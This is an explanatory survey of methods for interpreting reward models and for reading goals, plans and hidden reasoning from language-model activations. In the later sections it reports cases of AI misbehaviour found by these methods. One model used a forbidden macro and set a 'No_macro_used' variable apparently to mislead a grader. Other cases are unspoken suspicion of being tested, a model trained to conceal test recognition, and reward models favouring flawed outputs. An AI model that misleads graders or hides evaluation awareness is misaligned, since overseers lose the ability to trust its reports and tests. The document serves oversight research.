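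ARGO trains a language model to write rubrics. In each round, this writer drafts a batch of candidates. A second language model, which never changes, judges pairs of answers by each rubric, and ARGO measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the ones that matched well. Before the next round, ARGO reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's prompt to reflect what worked and what didn't. The objective is

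$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it. The KL term is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the reward model gives the first answer a 0.82 chance of being the better one. A rubric that leads the judge to say 0.75 has a penalty of about 0.01 on that pair, and one that leads it to say 0.40 has a penalty of about 0.37. The rubric therefore has to reproduce how strongly the reward model favours an answer, as well as which answer it favours.

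Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One had learned from the preferences of Population A, a general group similar to ChatGPT's users, and the other from those of Population B, experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. A top-scoring rubric for Population A ranked relevance first, concrete deliverables such as code, lists and names second, and accuracy fourth. It described deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and included a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. The Population B rubric put more weight on accuracy and on following instructions exactly, and it penalised answers that claimed actions the assistant hadn't taken, such as sending an email.

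An investigator would want to know about the Population A result, because a policy trained against that reward model could learn to deliver exactly what the user asked for, with errors that only a careful reader would notice. However, the two groups saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast between the rubrics does not come only from what the groups value.

On Population A, rubrics that ARGO trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on new comparisons, while rubrics trained directly on users' choices reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out noise in the users' choices. The better rubrics still got about one comparison in four wrong, where guessing would get half wrong. Some of their accuracy presumably comes from the judge's own standards for a good answer, which it would apply with almost any rubric.

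Early in training, the rubrics for Population B had elaborate rules, such as a cap on the total score whenever an answer contained an invented citation. Later rubrics omitted most of these rules and left the judge to weigh the criteria, and they matched the reward model better. The rubrics that matched best were therefore less explicit about how to trade one criterion against another, which is much of what an investigator wants to know.

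In a separate test, ARGO studied a reward model that compared web pages with the same content but different designs. The rubrics put most weight on content, layout and typography, and less on whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons because it looked better. Anyone could have found the broken buttons by clicking them, but the rubrics showed that the reward model's preference was part of a general pattern.

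### Finding preferences that nobody thought to test

ARGO fits its rubrics to ordinary pairs of answers, so it can miss preferences that rarely affect which answer wins. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead used ten open reward models, each with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. The vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

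The top answers for one small model included unsurprising words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". But the models disagreed more than their similar purpose would suggest. In a related test, Christian and colleagues had the models score more than 7,000 people, things and ideas that users of a public website had ranked. "Unconditional love" came first for five models, but "Sports bra" did for another. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the website's users. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The website's users are not a representative sample, but Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have taught the models to avoid words that often appear in offensive text.

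The method also showed that many of the reward models scored common words higher, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were. How common a word is has little to do with whether it is a good answer. Some preferences come from the language model that a reward model is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applied the same search and found that reward models built on Llama relatively favoured words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, or connection with others. It traced the difference to the base models, which is a reason to check a reward model against one built on a different base.

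The search is exhaustive only for very short answers. A Llama 3 model has about 16 billion possible two-token answers, and a program is far longer than two tokens. For longer texts, investigators need a way to guess which preferences are worth testing.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a method that guesses what is being rewarded from how the policy changes during training. A language model compares answers to the same prompts from copies of the policy saved at intervals during training, and proposes objectives in plain words, such as "increase response length". Other language models score the answers on each proposed objective, and the method keeps the one that best helps to predict the reward. The next round concentrates on prompts where the prediction is still poor, so that new objectives explain what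 the earlier ones missed. The method rejects an objective if a panel of language-model judges can't score answers on it consistently from its description, or if its scores don't follow a smooth trend over training.

In a case study, Chen and colleagues trained a policy with a small open reward model for helpfulness. One run of the Obj-Disco method assigned a weight of 0.35 to giving specific, clear advice, 0.27 to writing longer answers and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. The last is a misaligned objective that one would not have guessed from the reward model's label. Over 34 runs, the method found a misaligned objective 58.8% of the time, so a single run would have missed the problem about four times in ten. A version limited to 15 objectives that people had chosen in advance found one 44.1% of the time, and asking a language model to propose objectives from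 a random sample never found one.

To test completeness, the researchers trained new policies on the objectives they had discovered and scored them with the original reward model. The new policies reached more than 90% of the average score of policies trained on the original reward. This is limited evidence that the objectives are complete, because a policy can reach a similar score by behaving differently. The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. A policy that averages 1.7 where the original averages 3.2 has a ratio of 0.53, but adding 100 to every score would raise the ratio to 0.99 without changing any of the reward model's preferences. A comparison by people avoids this problem and modestly supports the method. When participants saw an answer from the original policy and picked the most similar of four others, they chose the Obj-Disco policy's answer 35.6% of the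 time, compared with 27.1% for the best alternative.

Obj-Disco also analyzes only the answers that the policy generated during training. If the reward model overrates something that no policy has produced yet, the checkpoints contain no evidence of it.

Other methods propose a bias and then test it. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model suggest and refine candidate biases, and found that a leading open reward model often favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 of a reward model's comparisons and filtered them with counterfactual tests, which check whether the preference changes when the supposed cause does. Six suspect patterns remained, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Such tests matter because a feature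 can predict a reward model's choices without causing them. Helpful answers often contain lists, for example, so a rubric that mentions lists can predict the choices even if the reward model responds only to helpfulness.

### Splitting a score into parts

A reward model's last step is simple enough to take apart exactly. The network turns the prompt and answer into a final list of activations $h$. The reward head, the small layer on top, has one weight for each activation. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, plus a constant:

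$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Suppose there are only three activations, with values 1.5, 0.4 and 0.8, and the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5. The products are 3.0, −0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 3.0. Adding a constant of 0.2 gives a score of 3.2. The weights define a direction, and apart from the constant, the score depends only on how far the activations extend along it. The same is true in real networks, which have thousands of activations, so a change that doesn't move them along this direction cannot affect the score.

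The three activations have no obvious meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder can rewrite them as a sum of features, each with a strength $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$, plus an error $e$ for whatever the features fail to capture. The score then splits in the same way:

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e + b'$$

where $b'$ combines the head's constant with any constant in the autoencoder. The term in brackets is the amount that one unit of a feature adds to the score. *IR$^3$* (2026) calls the resulting list of contributions a reward scorecard. The table shows an invented scorecard for two programs, A and B, that score 3.2 and 1.7.

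| Feature | Score per unit | Strength in A | Adds to A | Strength in B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks its inputs | +1.2 | 2.0 | +2.4 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Tidy comments | +0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Unused code | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Not captured by features | | | +0.1 | | +0.3 |
| Constant | | | +0.2 | | +0.2 |
| Score | | | 3.2 | | 1.7 |

Program A scores 1.5 points higher. Checking inputs adds 1.8 points to its lead, and tidy comments reduce it by 0.5. If tidy comments had added the 1.8 points and checking inputs had subtracted the 0.5, the scores might have looked much the same, but the investigator would have learned that the reward model mainly rewards comments.

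The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the names in the first column are correct. It also doesn't show how the network classified a program as checking its inputs, because that happened in earlier layers.

### Testing whether the features matter

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built SARM, a reward model whose score is exactly a sum over features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, removed all the later layers and attached a reward head directly to the features. They then trained the remaining layers and the head on ordinary preference pairs, keeping the autoencoder fixed. They used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

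GPT-4o named the features from examples of text that activated them. A feature for calculations and programming had a positive weight in the reward head, and one for harmful actions and advice had a negative weight. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 71.8 of a conventional reward model of the same size. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with random starting values, the score fell to 68.4. So using readable features didn't lower accuracy in this case, and training the autoencoder helped.

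To test whether they could control the scores, the researchers picked the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, while scores for other answers barely changed. The rise follows from the arithmetic, since changing a weight in a sum must change the sum wherever the feature is active. Because the other scores barely changed, the test also shows that the feature was active mostly on those safe answers, but it doesn't show that "safety" is the best name for the feature.

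SARM also explains only its own scores. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that such methods build new reward models rather than correct existing ones. If a different reward model had given the million-line program its high score, SARM might have scored it highly for other reasons.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied reward models after training instead of building the features in. They used Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 preference pairs related to safety. They fitted a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to a layer three-quarters of the way through each network and gave every feature a contrast score:

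$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ is the feature's total activation on preferred answers, $h_i^-$ is its total on rejected answers, and $C$ is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the features with the strongest contrast, and the researchers kept 32 of them.

They then flipped 5% of the training labels, choosing the pairs where these features indicated the clearest safety difference. After retraining, the larger model's safety accuracy fell from 94.9% to 75.1%, while its accuracy on general chat stayed near 90%. Flipping a random 5% left safety accuracy at 93.9%. So the features identified the training examples that the model's safety accuracy depended on, but a feature could identify these examples without itself affecting any score.

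Shi and colleagues addressed that question directly in a smaller test. They multiplied one safety feature's activation by five while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The preferred answer's score rose by 1.04 on average in the safety pairs and by 0.02 in the chat pairs. The layers above the feature were still in place, so the researchers could not have predicted this rise from the reward head's weights alone. They call the experiment preliminary, and a comparison with an unrelated feature of similar strength would make it more convincing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reduced some of the simpler biases in leading reward models with a related intervention, which removed the information that probes had found in the activations.

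Feature names remain a weak point. In SARM, one example for the feature named "ethical considerations" is a routine invitation to ask more questions, so the feature might partly reward polite endings. SAFER has a feature named "harmful or unsafe content" that is more active in rejected answers, but a person who read its examples described it as active on text about avoiding violence. One of the rejected answers refuses to give tips for a move in the video game *Dark Souls*, so the feature may respond to needless refusals, which is nearly the opposite of what its name suggests.

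In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the parts of a network that contribute most to a reward model's score are the parts that matter most. The software library of the same name splits a score exactly among the attention and feed-forward blocks in each layer. Nadaf applied it to two open 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs for each. The library can also split a score among sparse autoencoder features, but Nadaf leaves that experiment for future work.

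In Skywork, the last three feed-forward blocks contributed most to the score in nearly every pair. Nadaf then used patching to test whether each component was necessary, replacing its activations on the preferred answer with those from the rejected answer. Ranking components by the effect of patching gave a different order from ranking them by contribution. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. For one pair about helpfulness, the last feed-forward block contributed 5.6 points to the score, but patching the late blocks changed the score very little, while patching the first block changed it by 30.3 points.

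Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, arguing that other components can compensate for a change to a late block but not to an early one. The size of the early effect also suggests a problem with the patching. The average gap between preferred and rejected helpfulness answers in Skywork was only 6.4 points, so a patch to one block that changed the score by 30 probably put the network in a state unlike any it produces on real text. The patching test also covered only three pairs per model. It is good evidence that a large contribution doesn't prove a component is a cause, but weak evidence about which components are causes.

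In a second intervention in the same study, Nadaf found directions for six concepts, including agreement, confidence and hedging, and added each to Skywork's activations in varying amounts. The score rose in a nearly straight line every time, but the slope was always about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with the reward head, which is what simple arithmetic would give if the added activations reached the head almost unchanged. Confidence and hedging raised the score by similar amounts, although they are close to opposites. The directions may share something more general, such as the difference between a fluent answer and a poor one.

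Interventions have confirmed some of the internal readings, mostly for safety features in small models. They provide much less support for ranking components by their contributions. Another good test would be to write new answers based on a reading and check whether the reward model scores them as predicted. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes an early attempt on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which the researchers used features that affected the reward to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand.

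### Readable summaries and internal decompositions

People can discuss and correct a written rubric, and outsiders can produce one without access to the weights. An internal decomposition requires the weights and produces thousands of features with uncertain names, but it accounts for the whole score, including any part that nobody can explain. In the invented example, the features failed to capture 0.1 points of A's score and 0.3 of B's. An investigator could also add up the contributions of features that lack convincing names. A rubric doesn't show how much of the score comes from criteria it omits, although its disagreements with the reward model can reveal that something is missing.

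A short list of concepts may be nearly enough to explain ordinary preference data. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six widely used datasets. But those datasets record the preferences of human raters, who mostly respond to qualities they can notice. A reward model that judges better than people would also use something beyond those qualities.

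*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some possible true reward function that the criteria miss completely. The survey uses this to argue for rubrics over single scores, but a fixed rubric is also a finite set of criteria. The proof doesn't show that the omissions would be large in practice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more practical reason to expect omissions. Most of the weight in the rubrics it studied went to things an answer should contain. Listing all the ways an answer can be misleading or subtly false is much harder, and a superhuman judge should be most useful for noticing those.

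High agreement can hide such an omission. Suppose a superhuman reward model compares 1,000 pairs of programs. In 900 of them, its choice depends on qualities that reviewers recognise, such as clear structure and passing tests. In the other 100, it depends on an interaction between distant parts of the code that no reviewer would spot. A rubric that matches the reward model on all 900 and, by chance, on half of the other 100 will agree with it 95% of the time. That is far higher than the 76% ARGO achieved, yet the rubric leaves out the interaction, which is the only thing the reward model detects that people don't.

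A rubric could instead include the line "prefer secure code". This would be readable and probably true, but it wouldn't explain how the reward model recognises secure code. The language model applying the rubric would have to recognise it on its own. If it couldn't, the line wouldn't improve agreement, and ARGO might replace it with something easier to apply, such as "prefer code with error handling". The rubric would then make the reward model's criteria seem more ordinary than they were.

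Investigators would therefore learn the most from program pairs on which the best rubric and the reward model disagree. They could have auditors examine these pairs at length, and could use the internal decomposition to see which features favoured one program over the other. Some of those features may represent concepts that people have no name for, and others may be flaws in the reward model. If an unnamed feature contributed heavily, investigators could not tell which it was until an audit or a later failure showed which program was better.

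## Reading goals and plans from a model's activations

An investigator who knew exactly what the reward model rewarded would still have to find out what the policy is pursuing. When the coding assistant writes its million-line program, its activations might represent the situation (such as which parts of the program handle passwords), a target it is working toward, a plan for functions it hasn't written yet, and beliefs about how a grader will check the result. The target matters most and is the hardest to identify. The assistant could represent a security flaw because it intends to avoid the flaw, because it intends to leave the flaw in, or only because the prompt mentioned the flaw.

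### Looking for an objective in small agents

Small game-playing agents seem a good place to start, because researchers choose the reward and can retrain them with little compute. One simple idea is to train an agent on one reward until it plays well, retrain it on another reward in the same game, and see which weights change. The agent has already learned how the game works, so most of the change should be in its objective.

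This works only if the agent stores its objective separately and uses it to work out each move. An agent may instead have learned habits, such as moving right unless a wall is in the way. Retraining would then change the habits directly, and the investigator could not separate those changes from new knowledge of the game or from a new objective. Subtracting the changes from the original weights also might not produce an agent that avoids the second reward, because reversing a weight change doesn't simply reverse its effects.

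Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had more success with activations in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network that moves through mazes containing a piece of cheese, and found 11 channels, or groups of activations, that tracked where the cheese was. They could change which goal the network pursued by changing a single activation. But the network had several context-dependent goals, represented redundantly in many places. The CoinRun agent had also learned more than one proxy. Even in networks this small, an investigator should expect several partial goals instead of one objective stored in one place.

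### Decoding a language model's map of a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a map, a target and a plan in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to cross square grids of 7 to 15 cells a side, one move at a time. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with A for the agent's position, G for the goal and # for walls, and told the model to reach G in as few steps as possible. The researchers set the goal themselves, so the study tests whether investigators can find traces of a goal they already know.

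The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt explained how keys open doors, so the model may have applied those instructions where they weren't needed.

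To find out what the model represented about the grid, the researchers recorded its activations at the last three tokens before it began reasoning. They combined these activations with the coordinates of one cell and trained a probe to predict what the cell contained: the agent, the goal, a wall, open space, or the padding that brought smaller grids up to full size. Running the probe on every cell produces a map. On 11×11 grids, a non-linear probe, a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units, classified 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

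Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model stores the map non-linearly, but the design of the probes makes this hard to judge. For each possible label, such as "goal", the linear probe gives a cell the score

$$s_{\text{goal}}(x, y) = w \cdot h + a x + b y + c$$

where $h$ is the activations, $x$ and $y$ are the cell's coordinates, and the probe learns the other values. The term $w \cdot h$ is the same for every cell in the grid. If the goal moves from one corner to another, the activations change, but the difference between any two cells' goal scores stays exactly the same. This probe would therefore struggle to point to the right cell even if the network stored the goal's position in a very simple way. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each cell.

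The decoded map is also blurry. The non-linear probe correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal cells, depending on the size of the grid, but it often labelled their neighbours as goals too. This may be partly because the researchers gave the rare agent and goal cells extra weight in training. The probe's best single guess was less than two steps from the goal on average, even on 15×15 grids. The probe was much worse at finding walls.

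A map like this is good evidence that the model represents the situation, but weak evidence that it is trying to reach G, because the prompt contained G's position and a model could represent that position without pursuing it. One test would be to tell the model to avoid G or to reach some other cell. If the probe still located G just as well, it would be detecting the situation described in the prompt rather than the model's target.

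### Mistakes that make sense on the decoded map

The model might make a wrong move because it wasn't trying to reach the goal, or because it was trying but misjudged where things were. Similarly, a security flaw in the million-line program could be sabotage or an oversight. To investigate the model's mistakes, Arghal and colleagues compared them with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They interpret these as sensible moves based on an imprecise picture of the grid.

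This would be stronger evidence if the decoded map explained the model's moves better than the real grid did. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% were optimal on the real grid. On the 15×15 grids, about 13% of moves were optimal only on the decoded map and about 13% only on the real grid. On the 7×7 grids, the figures were about 1% and 9%. The model also has only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some mistakes would fit even an inaccurate map by chance.

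When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidate positions also gives each move more chances to count as optimal. The results are consistent with a model that pursues the goal using imperfect information, though probe errors could produce much of the same pattern.

### Decoding a plan and trying to change it

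Arghal and colleagues looked for a plan by training a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder had to predict all ten at once, because if it had predicted them one at a time, it could have relied on the tendency of one move to the right to follow another, without finding any plan in the activations.

The best decoder predicted the next move 66.5% of the time from activations just after the model's reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations before the reasoning. From the earlier activations, it predicted the first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases. Random moves would match 25% of the time for one move and 0.1% for five, but that baseline is easy to beat because routes often run straight for several cells. Larger decoders did not consistently do better, which the researchers take as a sign that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself. The larger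 decoders may instead have had too few examples to learn from, with only 3,000 training runs.

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map decoded by the probes fell from about 75% to 60%, but the model's next move became easier to predict. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to predict from activations recorded before the reasoning. An investigator looking for a long-range aim might therefore learn more from a model's activations before it starts to reason than from those just before it acts. Even a clearly decoded plan, however, would not explain why the model was pursuing it.

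The last experiment tested whether the activations controlled the model's moves. The researchers paired 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and in the best moves, then patched activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers at once changed it, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the last token before the answer.

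Patching every layer at the grid's tokens replaces nearly everything the model has computed about the grid, so it is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. Patching every layer at the last token probably copies a decision the model has already made. Neither result isolates a representation of the goal. The single-layer failures are more informative, because they include the layers and tokens where the probes had read the map. The model may not use the map at those points, or other layers may hold copies of the information that restore the original move. In the 2023 maze network, changing one activation had been enough to change the move.

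### Describing activations in words

A probe detects only what its designer chose to look for, which is a problem when nobody knows what the policy is pursuing. Researchers have therefore trained language models to read another model's activations and describe them in ordinary language. One such tool, an activation oracle, takes activations and a question, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and writes an answer. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, trained on about a million examples. Training the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of 10 hours on one high-end chip.

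An oracle can answer correctly without revealing anything about the model's thinking. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from the text, as any reader could. Answers can also be too generic to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which this was true of about half of the free-text answers.

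The method that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives the activations from one layer at one token, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the original activations. Training minimises the average squared error

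$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

where $h$ is the activations, $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer $V$, and $R$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

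$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the fraction would be 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

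The loss does not require descriptions to be readable or true. In some early experiments, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore have Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and write what a language model might be thinking where each passage stops. They first train the verbalizer and reconstructor on these summaries as a warm start, which brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a KL penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from this starting style. Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking therefore partly shape the descriptions.

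Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that unprompted descriptions are stronger evidence than an oracle's answers, because an oracle can guess from the question. In their tests, simply rewording a question shifted oracles' scores by up to 10 points. Unprompted descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Autoencoders have also helped auditors identify an objective that researchers had planted in a model.

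### Editing a description to test it

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the two outputs, and added it to the model's activations at the line break.

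The edit worked about half the time, giving endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines were odd or incoherent. The activations at the line break can therefore influence the rhyme, but this is only modest evidence of a plan, because the edited text often mentioned mice and the added vector may just have made the word "mouse" more likely.

The same method has turned up apparent reasoning about graders. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was supposed to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script called "No_macro_used", set to true. Its written output contained no reasoning about a grader, but the descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a way to mislead one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports similar findings from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in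 cases where neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. An investigator would want to know about any reasoning like this in the assistant that wrote the million-line program.

To test this kind of reading, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a much simpler task. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a reward function that favoured even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to mention a penalty instead of a reward and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit added nothing in favour of odd numbers, so the steering probably didn't work just by promoting a word.

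Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker interpretation. The added vector might act like a new line in the prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The model would then respond the same way whether its original state was a belief about reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward certain outputs. The model's preference for even numbers also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

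### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

If a model recognises a safety test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports how often the descriptions indicated that the model suspected it was being tested. They did so on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, and 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code. The model rarely or never voiced this suspicion in these tests. On real conversations, the figure was below 1%.

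These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. If such references occurred independently, a rate of about 6 per 1,000 descriptions would be enough to flag 26% of responses. The comparison with real conversations is therefore more informative than the 26% alone. The 26% is the share of responses flagged, not the model's estimate of the chance that it was being tested.

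The sampling can also miss relevant tokens. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions revealed suspicion in fewer responses than the model's own words did, because the model voiced it in only a small part of a long answer. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so using it to read all the activations from a million-line program would be impractical. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over many tokens before describing them. This helped to detect invented information, which the model represented throughout a passage, but made it harder to detect a secret word that was clearest at a single token.

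To check the measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model toward or away from recognising a test, and separately rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The measured suspicion rose and fell as they expected, although some of the differences were small. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond the same way. This matters for SWE-bench, where some descriptions referred to the benchmark's format by name, because a model might recognise the format without drawing any conclusion about who is watching.

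A direct check would need a record of what the model recognised in each case. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to provide one. The model adds § to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, but it avoids mentioning this in its reasoning. When told in the prompt that the conversation was not an evaluation, the model almost never added the sign.

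The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. They scored each method by the probability that it rated a random response with the sign above a random response without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On four benchmarks, the best median scores were 0.66 for linear probes, 0.63 for activation oracles and 0.72 for the Jacobian lens, which, like the logit lens, translates activations into likely words. Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders. The sign mostly followed exam-like formats, so a method could fail to predict it and still detect suspicion about the purpose of a request.

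One of the probes was good for steering but useless for detection. Pushing activations in its direction raised the share of responses that used the sign from 5% to 41% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. As a detector, the same direction had a median score of 0.49. An intervention can therefore change behaviour in the expected way even if its direction is a poor guide to what the model represents without the intervention.

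### Invented details and recurring themes

The descriptions often contain confabulations, which are false details that sound believable. In the couplet example, one description quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a record that the passage didn't mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about the text are plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

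Anthropic's researchers therefore trust themes that recur across several tokens more than any single claim. When they compared descriptions from the last 10 tokens of a passage, recurring claims were more likely to be true. This affected how they interpreted an apparent case of deception. They had rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the network's features supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool.

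Repetition is weaker evidence than it may appear, because activations at neighbouring tokens contain much of the same information and one verbalizer describes them all, so it can make the same error repeatedly. The researchers could test the rule only on claims about the text, which anyone can check, and had no similar way to check claims about the model's motives.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might identify the state from the words alone, so the claim about the decision could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

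*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this possibility on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by warm-starting an autoencoder on false statements. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% after a normal warm start, even though only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. One likely reason is that its descriptions still correctly quoted the last token of the text, which earlier work had found to be the most useful part for reconstruction. The normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims was also low, falling from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

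In another experiment from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Claude added remarks expressing a love of Carthage to every warm-start summary. Training removed almost all of them, since they took up space without helping the reconstructor. This gives some reassurance that irrelevant biases in the summaries won't survive training, though a false claim that helps identify the activations is more likely to.

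More training may not fix the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour, though a richer training signal curbed the increase. Bazzani and Mossing improved accuracy by rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training, but the descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training.

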